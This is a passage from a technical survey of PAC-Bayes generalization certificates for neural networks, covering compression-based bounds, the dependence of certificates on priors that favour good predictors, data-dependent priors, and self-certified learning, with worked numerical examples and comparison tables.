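Each bit therefore adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence, and a kilobyte of 8,192 bits adds 5,678. The 5,144 nats in Dziugaite and Roy's best case correspond to a file of 0.9 kilobytes. The term for the length is small by comparison. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, suggest giving equal weight to all lengths up to 2⁷² bits, which adds 50 nats.

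The decoder, like any other prior, has to be independent of the data. A decoder that already contained the trained network could reproduce it from a one-bit file, and the resulting certificate would be invalid.

Zhou and colleagues used standard methods for compressing networks to get short files. They first pruned the network, setting most of its weights to zero, so the file needed to record only the positions and values of the rest. They then quantized the remaining weights, replacing each with a value from a short list called the codebook. With 16 values in the codebook, each weight takes 4 bits instead of the usual 32. Arithmetic coding can shorten the positions further, because it uses fewer bits for common symbols than for rare ones. For example, a symbol that makes up half of a message takes about one bit, and one that makes up a sixteenth takes about four.

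A compressed file may still record the weights more precisely than the predictions require. Zhou and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the non-zero weights, as Dziugaite and Roy had done. They also replaced each file in the prior with a Gaussian around the weights it describes. The Gaussians of files with similar weights overlap, so the prior gives the noisy network more probability than its own file alone would provide. This reduces the KL divergence, and the reduction in bits can be subtracted from the file size.

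They applied this to LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network with 431,000 weights, trained on the ten-class version of MNIST. Pruning left 1.5% of the weights. The compressed file was 8.1 kilobytes, and the adjustment for noise reduced its effective size to 6.23 kilobytes, or about 35,400 nats. With 60,000 training images, this gives a certified error rate of at most 46%. At this size, even a network with no training errors would have a bound of about 45%.

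Zhou and colleagues' main result concerns ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They compressed MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, to an effective size of 350 kilobytes. The compressed network misclassified 35% of the training images, and its certificate was 96.5%. The certificate is 89% if a prediction counts as correct whenever the right class is among the network's five best guesses. Random guessing would have error rates of 99.9% and 99.5%, so both certificates are non-vacuous, but only barely. They depend on Catoni's sharper bound, since the square-root form would have exceeded 100%.

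Zhou and colleagues write that the bounds are "far from tight" and calculate that, for a useful bound, a network with 10% training error and 30% test error on ImageNet would have to fit into about 30 kilobytes. Its certificate would then be about 32% by kl inversion.

### Smaller files through random subspaces

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, got much smaller files by restricting training from the start. They wrote the network's D weights as

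θ = θ₀ + Pw

Here θ₀ is a random initialization, w is a list of d numbers, where d is much smaller than D, and P is a fixed random matrix that turns w into changes to all D weights. Training adjusts only w. The decoder can generate θ₀ and P from a random seed chosen in advance, so the file only needs to describe w.

They then quantized w and continued training, adjusting the numbers and the codebook together so that the network could adapt to the rounding. Arithmetic coding takes about d·H bits, where H is the entropy of the codebook values:

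H = −Σ pₖ·log₂ pₖ

and pₖ is the fraction of the numbers that have the k-th value. For MNIST, the best certificate came from d = 1,000 and seven values. If all seven were equally common, H would be 2.81, so w would take about 2,810 bits. The codebook and the frequencies add another 182. The reported size is 0.38 kilobytes, or about 2,200 nats, compared with the 35,400 of Zhou and colleagues. The certificate fell from 46% to 11.6%.

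Lotfi and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one with the best certificate. To account for this search, they recorded the chosen settings in the file. A choice among eight combinations, for example, adds three bits. When they repeated the procedure with pruning instead of the random subspace, the MNIST certificate was 47.9%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the subspace.

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the file was 1.2 kilobytes and the bound was 58.2%. For ImageNet, the file was 46.3 kilobytes, and the paper gives the bound as 93.5% in its tables and 94.1% in its text. With shuffled labels on CIFAR-10, the bound was 100% for every value of d. Lotfi and colleagues show by a counting argument that this is unavoidable. A short file that reproduced the shuffled labels would be a compressed version of them, and almost no list of random labels can be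 compressed by more than a few bits.

The certificate applies to a single network without noise, which its developers could release. However, this quantized network from the subspace is less accurate than one trained in the usual way. The file sizes and certificates imply that it misclassified roughly 30% of its training images on CIFAR-10 and roughly 70% on ImageNet. Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether its certificate can be extended to an uncompressed network.

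Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, criticize the claim that these bounds explain generalization. They recomputed the bounds for growing training sets and found that the KL divergence stayed almost constant, while the training error of the quantized network rose towards its test error. They conclude that the bounds are tight mainly because this training error is large, so the bounds reflect the quality of the compression more than why the original network generalizes. The certificates are still valid, but developers can get a tight one by accepting a poor network, which is of little use if they want to deploy a good one.

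Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that uses the probability v that random weights produce a function that fits the whole training set. The KL divergence is then ln(1/v), as for Catoni's posterior in the previous section. On two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection of clothing images) and CIFAR-10, the bound is close to the test error and ranks the three tasks correctly by difficulty. Nobody can compute v directly for a large network, so Zhang and Louis estimate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates very wide networks. The result is a certificate only if the estimate of v is not too high. It also applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data, not to the network that SGD finds.

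### Where data-free priors stand

Later work has improved the optimization of Gaussian posteriors. In October 2025, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* introduced new closed-form versions of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. If K is the right-hand side of that bound, one of them is

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + K + √( 2·r(ρ)·K )

In the previous section's example, with an empirical risk of 3% and K = 0.0835, the new formula gives 18.4%, compared with 23.4% for the square-root form and 15.4% for the exact inversion. Like the bound of Thiemann and colleagues, it is mainly useful as a training objective. The paper also shows how to compute the gradient of the inverted kl, so training can minimize the exact bound without a closed form.

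Even with these improvements, the best certificates were 31.5% on MNIST and 73.8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network had only 9,946 weights, and optimization tended to fail on larger networks. For the deeper ones, the posterior stayed at the prior, so the KL divergence was zero and the bound was vacuous. The paper presents its CIFAR-10 certificates as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, but Lotfi and colleagues had reported one of 58.2% three years earlier.

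The table below compares certificates for the 0–1 loss obtained with priors that use no data. The figures for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues come from Lotfi and colleagues, who computed the CIFAR-10 figure themselves using the Pérez-Ortiz method.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 46% | – | 96.5% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 21.7% | 89.9% | – |
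| Lotfi and colleagues | 11.6% | 58.2% | 93.5% |
| *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* | 31.5% | 73.8% | – |

The 2025 paper calls the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks "significantly weaker" than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data. It attributes this to the KL penalty, which grows with the number of weights even when a task requires far fewer degrees of freedom. Random subspaces avoid some of this penalty, which may be why the compression bounds are tighter. *From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) reported that data-independent Gaussian priors still could not give non-vacuous bounds for its larger CIFAR-10 networks, which had 5.9 and 13.2 million weights.

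Better starting weights lower the certificate much more than better formulas do. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the random θ₀ with a network already trained on ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 certificate fell from 58.2% to 35.1%. The file shrank only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.0 kilobytes, but the network it described was much more accurate. With a prior trained on part of CIFAR-10, the certificate fell to 16.6%.

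## Why must the prior already favour good predictors?

Picard-Weibel and colleagues explain that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible certificate depends only on how many errors models drawn from the prior make on the sample. If almost none of these untrained models do well, no posterior can give a tight certificate, which is why better starting weights improve a certificate so much.

### The best certificate a prior allows

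Catoni's simple bound shows this most directly, because the Gibbs posterior minimizes it exactly. Substituting that posterior into the bound gives the lowest certificate that the prior allows for a given λ:

best certificate = −(1/λ)·ln E_π[e^(−λ·r(h))] + ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/8n

The posterior no longer appears. The developers fix n, δ and λ in advance, so only the average of e^(−λ·r(h)) over the prior can still vary. That average depends only on how much of the prior's probability lies on models with no training errors, on models with one error, and so on. The number of weights in the network matters only if it changes these shares.

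Models with few errors dominate the average, because e^(−λ·r(h)) shrinks quickly as r(h) grows. In the earlier example, with 500 training examples and λ = 100, half of the prior's weight was on a perfect classifier and the certificate was 6.2%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare this with a prior that puts all its weight on one classifier with a 10% error rate. Its average risk is much lower, but its certificate is worse, because the prior contains nothing better for the posterior to move to. One can even make the perfect classifier quite rare before the advantage disappears:

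| Prior | Average empirical risk | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 on a perfect classifier, the rest on one that is wrong half the time | 25% | 6.2% |
| 1/1,000 on the perfect classifier | 50% | 12.4% |
| 1/1,000,000 on the perfect classifier | 50% | 19.3% |
| All on a classifier with 10% errors | 10% | 15.5% |

Each time the prior weight on the perfect classifier halves, the KL divergence grows by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The bound divides this by λ = 100, so each halving adds 0.69 percentage points to the certificate.

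Picard-Weibel and colleagues' first theorem extends the result to a large family of bounds. A bound B belongs to the family if it depends on the posterior only through r(ρ) and a divergence of the form E_π[D(ρ(h)/π(h))], where D is a convex function. For the KL divergence, D(x) = x ln x. The square-root and kl forms both belong. Let μ be the distribution of r(h) when h is drawn from the prior. If a larger divergence never lowers the bound, then

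min over ρ of B(ρ, π, r) = B_min(μ)

where the function B_min is the same for every set of predictors (strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since the best value may only be approached). To see why, take any posterior and even out the ratio ρ(h)/π(h) among all models with the same number of training errors. This leaves r(ρ) unchanged, and by Jensen's inequality the divergence can't increase. The best posterior therefore weights models by their number of errors and nothing else. Its divergence from the prior is a divergence between two distributions of error rates, however many weights the networks have.

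The theorem implies that a useful certificate is possible only if a model drawn at random from the prior is more likely to fit the true labels well than to fit shuffled ones. Suppose someone shuffles the labels of ten equally common classes. A valid bound on the error rate must then be at least 90% for almost every sample. If models from the prior made errors on the true labels at the same rates as on the shuffled ones, the best certificate for the true labels would also be at least 90%.

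The second theorem compares two priors, and it also assumes that the bound never falls as the empirical risk rises. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the distributions of empirical risk under the two priors. If μ₁([0, x]) ≥ μ₂([0, x]) for every error rate x, then B_min(μ₁) ≤ B_min(μ₂). So moving prior weight towards models with fewer errors never makes the best certificate worse.

### How much weight is enough?

For a target certificate G, the formula for the best certificate can be rearranged into a condition on the prior:

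E_π[e^(−λ·r(h))] ≥ (1/δ)·e^(−λG + λ²/8n)

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4nG, where it equals e^(−2nG²)/δ. Each model contributes at most its prior weight to the left-hand side, and models with many errors contribute almost nothing, so the good models must account for nearly all of the required amount.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues' third theorem makes this precise for every λ. If the simple bound gives a certificate of G, then for any α between 0 and 1,

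π( r(h) ≤ G/(1 − α) ) ≥ (α/δ)·e^(−2nG²)

This holds when G is at least √(ln(1/δ)/2n). Below that value, the simple bound can't reach the target with any prior.

They apply the theorem to MNIST with n = 60,000, a target of 1.5% and 96.5% confidence, which makes the exponent 2nG² equal to 27. With α = 1/11, the prior has to put about 5 × 10⁻¹² of its weight on predictors with at most 1.65% training error. Their numerical calculation gives a stricter condition, in which the prior has to put 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ of its weight on predictors with less than 1% error. That weight corresponds to a KL divergence of about 23.7 nats, far less than the 5,144 nats of Dziugaite and Roy's best network.

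Good predictors are extremely rare among arbitrary ones, so even a weight of one part in 200 billion is hard to provide. If a model labels each of the 60,000 images at random, the probability that it gets at least 98.35% of them right is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Picard-Weibel and colleagues therefore consider a much more favourable prior. They suppose that the images fall into 20 equal clusters, two for each digit, and that every model in the prior already recognizes the clusters perfectly, with only the cluster labels chosen at random. One wrong label produces a 5% error rate, so all 20 have to be right, which has probability 10⁻²⁰. This is still more than 100 million times smaller than the required weight.

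### The numbers depend on the bound

The shortfall is partly due to the simple bound, which is loose when there are few errors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that a tighter bound would relax their requirement, but they don't calculate by how much. This is easy to calculate in the cluster model. The table below gives 96.5% certificates for a posterior restricted to models without training errors. The simple bound uses the best λ in each row.

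| What the prior leaves to chance | Weight on error-free models | KL divergence, nats | Simple bound | kl inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 known groups is which digit | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| Labels of 20 clusters | 10⁻²⁰ | 46 | 2.0% | 0.09% |
| Labels of 100 clusters | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 4.4% | 0.40% |
| Labels of 400 clusters | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 921 | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| Labels of all 60,000 images | 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 138,155 | vacuous | 90.0% |

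The kl bound certifies an error rate of 0.09% with the same 20-cluster prior that missed the 1.5% target. To certify 1.5%, the developers need a prior weight of only about 10⁻³⁹⁰ on error-free models. The 5 × 10⁻¹² requirement therefore comes from one bound, not from PAC-Bayes in general.

The general point still holds, because the bound in every row is still higher when the prior is less informative. With no training errors and 60,000 examples, each halving of the weight adds only about 0.001 percentage points to the kl certificate, so a prior can be wrong about a great deal and still give a low bound. But in the last row, the prior contains no information about which images belong together, and the halvings add up to a bound of 90%, the error rate of guessing. That bound is almost exactly right, since memorized labels don't help on new images.

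The cluster model also makes the problem look easier than it is, because it assumes a prior in which every model already sorts handwritten digits into 400 clean clusters. Nobody has such a prior, and that sorting is most of what a network has to learn.

Some bounds fall outside the family because they use more of the sample than its average loss. Examples are Tolstikhin and Seldin's 2013 empirical-Bernstein bound, which also uses the variance of the losses on the sample, and the coin-betting bounds of Jang and colleagues. Picard-Weibel and colleagues see such bounds as a way to bring in more information about how well a predictor will generalize. For 0–1 loss, however, the first theorem still applies when a bound uses the variance, because the sample variance of a model's losses is a function of its error rate. One can still even out the posterior among models with equal error rates without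 making the bound worse.

### Data-free priors that meet the requirement

The description-length priors of the previous section satisfy these conditions without using any data from the task, by favouring networks with short files. Lotfi and colleagues' MNIST network has a divergence of about 2,200 nats, which corresponds to a prior weight of roughly 10⁻⁹⁵⁵, and its certificate is 11.6%. The simple bound would have given at least 13.5% even if the network had made no training errors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept the result but credit whatever insight it offers to the compression heuristic, not to PAC-Bayes theory. Choosing such a prior amounts to guessing that a small network can do the task, and for natural images the guess is good enough to give a non-vacuous certificate.

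Random initialization may also favour useful functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions from these inputs to the output, and a uniform prior would give each a penalty of 89 nats. They sampled up to 10 billion sets of random weights and found that some functions came up far more often than others. The frequencies fitted a rule in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its frequency rank. By that rule, the penalty is only 4.5 nats for the most common function and 18 for the millionth. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression algorithm could shorten their output tables. The network generalized poorly when the function it had to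 learn was complex.

This bias doesn't make every random initialization a good prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that the output of a very wide fully connected network with suitably scaled Gaussian weights becomes insensitive to the input as layers are added. Models drawn from such a prior give almost the same output for every image, so the certificate is loose or vacuous.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure the prior weight around trained networks. They recorded how far they could move from the trained weights in many random directions before the network's predictions changed noticeably. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated a probability of about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), which corresponds to 830 million nats. A certificate based on that region alone would need hundreds of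 millions of independent examples.

The estimate is probably too low, since the method tends to miss the few directions in which the region extends furthest. It also counts only networks near Pythia that make almost the same predictions, whereas a certificate can use the prior probability of every low-risk network. Comparing the regions around different networks is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers to a low training loss on CIFAR-10, one of which was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. The region around the network that generalized worse was smaller, as expected if random initialization favours networks that generalize.

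Developers may not be able to use all the probability that a prior puts on good predictors. The first theorem minimizes over every possible posterior, but a Gaussian around one trained network covers only a small part of the suitable weight settings. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) avoids this loss by defining the prior and posterior over functions instead of weights, which adds together the probabilities of all weight settings that compute the same function. The probability of a function is then difficult to estimate, as with the Gaussian-process estimates of Zhang and Louis.

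### An easy task with no good prior

For some tasks, learning is easy but PAC-Bayes bounds can't show it. Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), study one of the simplest, finding a cut-off k on the natural numbers. Numbers up to k are labelled −1 and larger numbers are labelled +1. A learner that picks any cut-off consistent with the sample needs fewer than 50 examples to get its risk below 25% with 99% confidence, whatever distribution the numbers come from.

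Livni and Moran prove that no PAC-Bayes bound of the usual kind can give such a guarantee. For every learning algorithm, every sample size and every number N, there is a distribution with a perfect cut-off on which the algorithm fails in the following sense. Whatever the prior, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

KL(ρ‖π) > N or R(ρ) > 1/4

The prior may even depend on the distribution, but it has to spread its weight over all the places where the cut-off might be. If there are M equally likely places, each gets a weight of 1/M, and the divergence is ln M, which grows without limit as M increases.

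Developers who know which numbers are common can avoid this by listing a few cut-offs, spaced so that one is always nearly right, and restricting the learner to that list. Livni and Moran therefore fix the learner first and then construct a distribution to defeat it. They use Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, to find a large set of numbers on which the learner's output depends almost entirely on the order of the examples and not on their values. On that set, moving one example also moves the learner's cut-off, and no single prior can be close to all the resulting posteriors.

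The practical effect is small. Livni and Moran call the mild dependence on the size of the domain perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. For numbers up to M, the required sample size grows at least as fast as log* M, the number of times one must take the logarithm of M to get down to 1. With logarithms to base 2, log* of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ is 5. With 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all 2⁶⁴ cut-offs gives a KL divergence of 44 nats for any single cut-off, and one that fits 3,000 examples has a certified error rate of at most 1.7% at 95% confidence. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) nevertheless treats the result as a deficiency of standard PAC-Bayes bounds and offers alternatives for every class of predictors with finite VC dimension, which includes the cut-offs.

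### Where could a good prior come from?

If good certificates need good priors, we would like a general reason to expect a particular prior to be good. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that data alone can't supply such a reason. They consider functions that map each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Someone observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and wants to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible values of f(0) occurs in the same number of them. Anyone who guesses f(x) = x must therefore already prefer it to the other functions that fit.

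This is a version of the No Free Lunch theorem. Experience with earlier tasks doesn't remove the problem, because the same count applies to sequences of tasks, and any function can still follow the earlier ones. PAC-Bayes theory doesn't favour sensible priors either. As Ebtekar and colleagues point out, applying the same invertible transformation to the prior and the posterior leaves the KL divergence unchanged. A sensible prior and a scrambled copy therefore get the same bound on the gap between risk and empirical risk. The scrambled prior gives a worse certificate only because its models fit the sample badly.

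Their proposed answer is Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. Loss here is logarithmic, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. On any sequence of data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a program with weight w by at most ln(1/w), which resembles the penalty in a PAC-Bayes bound.

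The usual objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring length relative to all the information a learner already has. For example, the words "Text of Hamlet" are a complete description of the play for a reader who owns a copy. They prove that, up to a constant, a rival can beat the mixture by at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the learner lacks. Since no short program can create such information, they conclude that no method a learner could realistically use will do much better than the mixture.

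That is an argument for favouring short descriptions, but it doesn't produce a certificate. Nobody can compute the mixture, and the guarantee fails for 0–1 loss. For any rule that predicts one bit at a time, there is a sequence on which every prediction is wrong, while always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would be right at least half the time. The result also doesn't imply that the mixture will predict well on a given task, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. Their setup can also conflict with the conditions of PAC-Bayes, because their learner may look things up on the internet. If the certification sample is there too, a decoder with internet access is no longer independent of the sample.

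### A good prior need not be a believed one

Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue from their theorems that anyone who expects a better bound on meaningful data than on noise must believe that the prior favours good predictors. They find this hard to reconcile with the common view that the prior is only a device for calculating the bound.

The two views are compatible. Developers use their beliefs to decide whether a prior is worth trying, but those beliefs don't affect whether the bound is valid or how tight it is. Its tightness depends on how much weight the prior puts on good predictors.

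Developers who can't decide between 1,000 priors can fix all of them before seeing the sample, give each an equal share of δ, and report the best certificate. This adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the bound's complexity term. For a posterior with no training errors on 60,000 examples, the certificate rises by about 0.01 percentage points. The certificate can therefore be tight even if 999 of the priors are useless.

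## What changes when part of the data is used to choose the prior?

Developers who have no good prior can learn one from data, as long as they don't use the same data to compute the certificate. They set aside m of their n training examples, train a network on them and centre the prior on its weights. The other n − m examples form the certification sample. The posterior may still depend on all n. If r_C(ρ) is the posterior's empirical risk on the certification sample alone, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound becomes

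kl(r_C(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√(n − m)/δ) ) / (n − m)

Developers can use m of the n examples to choose the prior because the examples are independent. Once those m are drawn, the prior is fixed, and the remaining examples are still independent draws from the same distribution. The proof works as before, with n − m in place of n, and it covers every posterior at once, including one trained on all n examples. The chance that the bound fails is at most δ whatever the m examples turn out to be, so it is at most δ overall.

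The split usually makes the KL divergence much smaller, but the bound then divides it by a smaller number of examples, those not used to choose the prior. In the earlier example with 60,000 images, an empirical risk of 3% and a divergence of 5,000 nats gave a certificate of 15.4%. If half of the images are used to choose the prior and the empirical risk stays the same, the certificate improves only if the divergence falls below about 2,500 nats. A divergence of 50 nats gives a certificate of 4.2%. However, using too much data for the prior weakens the certificate. With 59,000 images used for the prior and 1,000 left over, the certificate can't be lower than 5.5% at the same empirical risk, even if the posterior is identical to the prior.

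### Early use with linear classifiers

Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor introduced the split in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2007). They certified support vector machines, which are linear classifiers on a large set of features computed from the input. The prior and the posterior were Gaussians with variance 1 in every direction, so the KL divergence was half the squared distance between their centres. A classifier trained on a subset of the data determined the direction of the prior's centre, and another trained on the whole training set determined the posterior. They admit that this might look like "cheating" and answer that the subset is not used to compute the empirical risk.

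Learning the prior's direction from data can loosen the bound if the prior's distance from zero is fixed. On Ringnorm, a two-class dataset of 7,400 examples, the bound was 21.2% with a prior centred at zero. When Ambroladze and colleagues used half of the training set to choose the prior's direction but allowed only one distance from zero, the bound rose to 26.5%. It fell to 10.9% when they fixed ten possible distances in advance and kept the best. Choosing among ten distances adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the bound's complexity term. On three other datasets, the best bounds were 3 to 7 percentage points lower than with the prior at zero. All of these bounds were still far above the test error, which was 2.6% on Ringnorm.

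In *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (2012), Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues replaced the union bound over distances with a single prior that mixes the ten Gaussians. The divergence from a mixture is at most the divergence from any one component plus the logarithm of one over that component's weight, so the mixture gives a bound at least as tight as the union bound. They also tried a prior that is wider along the learned direction than across it.

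### Can data improve on a perfect choice of prior?

A learned prior might be only a substitute for knowing the data distribution. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, asked what the best prior would be for someone who did know it. They used a linear form of the bound, with a number β between 0 and 1 fixed in advance:

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ)/β + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2β(1 − β)n )

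This resembles the bound of Thiemann and colleagues, with β in place of 1 − λ/2. Its average over samples depends on the prior only through the average KL divergence. For a fixed training algorithm, let ρ_S be the posterior that sample S produces, and let ρ̄ be the average of these posteriors over all possible samples. Then, for any prior,

E_S[KL(ρ_S‖π)] = E_S[KL(ρ_S‖ρ̄)] + KL(ρ̄‖π)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when π equals ρ̄. The best prior is therefore the expected posterior, which Dziugaite and colleagues call the oracle prior. John Langford and Avrim Blum had found this in 2003 for predictors without training errors. The oracle prior is valid because it depends on the distribution but not on the sample, but computing it requires knowing the distribution. The remaining divergence is the mutual information I between the sample and a model drawn from the posterior.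 It measures, in nats, how much information the trained model contains about the particular examples in the sample.

Surprisingly, some data can improve even on this prior. Suppose the prior may depend on m of the examples. The best choice is then the average of the posteriors over all samples that contain those m examples, which Dziugaite and colleagues call the data-dependent oracle prior. Its average divergence is I_m, the information that the model reveals about the other n − m examples to someone who already knows the m. On average, the linear bound is tighter with this prior exactly when

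I/n − I_m/(n − m) > 2(1 − β)·B + (ln(1/δ)/n)·( m/(n − m) )

The left-hand side is the gain in information per certified example. On the right, B is the excess bias, which is the empirical risk on the certification sample minus the empirical risk on all n examples. If the developers choose the m examples at random, B is zero on average. The last term accounts for dividing ln(1/δ) by n − m instead of n, and is small unless the developers use most of the data to choose the prior.

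The gain is positive only if the m examples used to choose the prior affect the final model more, per example, than the others do. If a learner ignores the order of its examples, no group has this extra influence, so the ordinary oracle prior is better. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) usually takes smaller steps as training goes on, so early examples can matter more.

Dziugaite and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear classifier trained on 100 examples. A few coordinates of each input reveal the label exactly, and the other 1,000 are noise. The learner goes through the examples once. The t-th example changes the weights in proportion to 1/t, so the first 24 examples contribute 98% of the variance that noise in the data adds to the weights. The learner then adds Gaussian noise to the final weights, which turns them into a posterior distribution.

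With the oracle prior, the average divergence is about 50 nats. Even without training errors, the linear bound is then at least 2·(50 + 3)/100, or about 1.1, which is vacuous. If the prior may use the first 24 examples, the divergence falls to about 1 nat and the bound to about 0.15. The gain in the condition above is 0.48, while the excess bias is practically zero and the last term is 0.01. (These divergences assume a variance of 1 for the learner's own noise. The paper prints 4, but its formulas give the reported 1.1, and the best result at 24 examples, only with 1.)

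The example shows that data can be essential, but not that they usually are, because Dziugaite and colleagues built it for this purpose by adding the shrinking steps to an existing example. In practice, developers don't have the oracle prior, and they gain from a split mainly by learning about an unknown distribution from the m examples.

### Learned priors for neural networks

Dziugaite and colleagues had to approximate the ideal prior for networks trained by SGD. Among Gaussians with a fixed, equal variance for every weight, the best centre is the average of the final weights over all training sets that begin with the same m examples. They estimated this average by running SGD on those m examples only. This run started from the same random weights as the full run and used the examples in the same order, so the two runs were identical until the full run reached new data. The prior may use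 both the starting weights and the order because they are random.

They also ran SGD on the m examples plus fresh ones from outside the training set, to see how much a better estimate of the prior's centre would help. Once the prior had 40% of the training data, the fresh examples no longer brought it closer to the final weights. They also measured the squared distance between the prior's weights and the final weights, divided by the size of the certification sample. For a fully connected network on MNIST, this was smallest when the prior had more than 20% of the data, and for LeNet-5 when it had between 0 and 10%.

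The best certificate on MNIST was about 11% with a posterior centred on the SGD weights. Zhou and colleagues had reported 46%, but Lotfi and colleagues later reached 11.6% for a compressed network without using any data for the prior. The certificates got worse as training continued and the training error fell. Dziugaite and colleagues suggest that the extra steps change the weights in ways that the prior can't predict.

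Training the posterior to minimize the bound itself gave much better certificates. For a fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 600 units, the average certificate was 30.3% with a prior centred on random weights and 3.1% with a prior trained on 70% of the data. The test error of the Gibbs predictor fell from 11.6% to 2.2%. For ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, the certificate on CIFAR-10 was about 23%, with a test error of about 20%. The same network trained in the ordinary way had a test error of about 16%, so the certified predictor was somewhat less accurate than the one a developer would normally release.

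In a 2019 preprint, Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári reported a certificate of 2.3% for the same MNIST architecture with a data-free prior. Dziugaite and colleagues corresponded with them but still could not reproduce it. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, builds on that preprint but reports 31.6% with a data-free prior, close to the 30.3% that Dziugaite and colleagues found. The two groups agree that a learned prior makes a roughly tenfold difference to the certificate here.

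### Training objectives and self-certified learning

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared three training objectives, all based on looser forms of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. One uses the square-root form and another uses the bound of Thiemann and colleagues. The third uses a new quadratic form, in which K is again the right-hand side of the kl bound:

R(ρ) ≤ ( √(r(ρ) + K/2) + √(K/2) )²

In the example with 60,000 images and a data-free prior, the quadratic bound gives 22.3%, the same as the bound of Thiemann and colleagues at its best λ. The two formulas always agree at that λ, but training with them produced different networks. The objective with λ usually gave lower test errors, and the quadratic one gave tighter certificates.

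Training requires a smooth loss, and the bounds require a loss between 0 and 1. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. To keep the loss between 0 and 1, they raised any probability below 0.00001 to that value and divided the loss by its new maximum of 11.5. After training, they used kl inversion to compute a separate certificate for the 0–1 loss, with 96.5% confidence.

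The table shows their results for the quadratic objective on MNIST and the square-root objective on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network had 15 layers and about 13 million weights. The last column is the test error of the network at the centre of the prior.

| Task and network | Data used for the prior | Certificate | Test error, Gibbs predictor | Test error, prior centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 31.6% | 9.2% | 87.9% |
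| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 21.7% | 5.1% | 94.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 50% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 70% | 16.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call these methods promising examples of self-certified learning, because every training example helps fit the posterior and some also help certify it. They add that claiming to have achieved self-certified learning would require tests on many datasets and architectures. In a later paper, *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues count a certificate as tight if it has the same order of magnitude as the best published test error. The CIFAR-10 certificates are close to the test errors of the networks they certify, but they don't meet that standard,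 because the best published CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more accurate. A later section considers whether a developer would do better to use the certification sample as an ordinary test set.

### Why the posterior hardly moves

The last two columns of the table are almost identical wherever the prior is learned. On MNIST, the certification sample contained 30,000 images, and training on them did not noticeably improve the predictor.

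The reason is that the KL divergence grows quickly as the posterior moves away from a narrow prior. If the posterior keeps the prior's variance σ², the KL divergence is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². Halving σ therefore quadruples the KL divergence for the same movement. In a network with 13 million weights, shifting every weight by one hundredth of σ adds 650 nats. With 15,000 certification examples and an empirical risk of 15.5%, that raises the certificate from about 17% to 28%. Very few movements reduce the errors enough to offset this increase.

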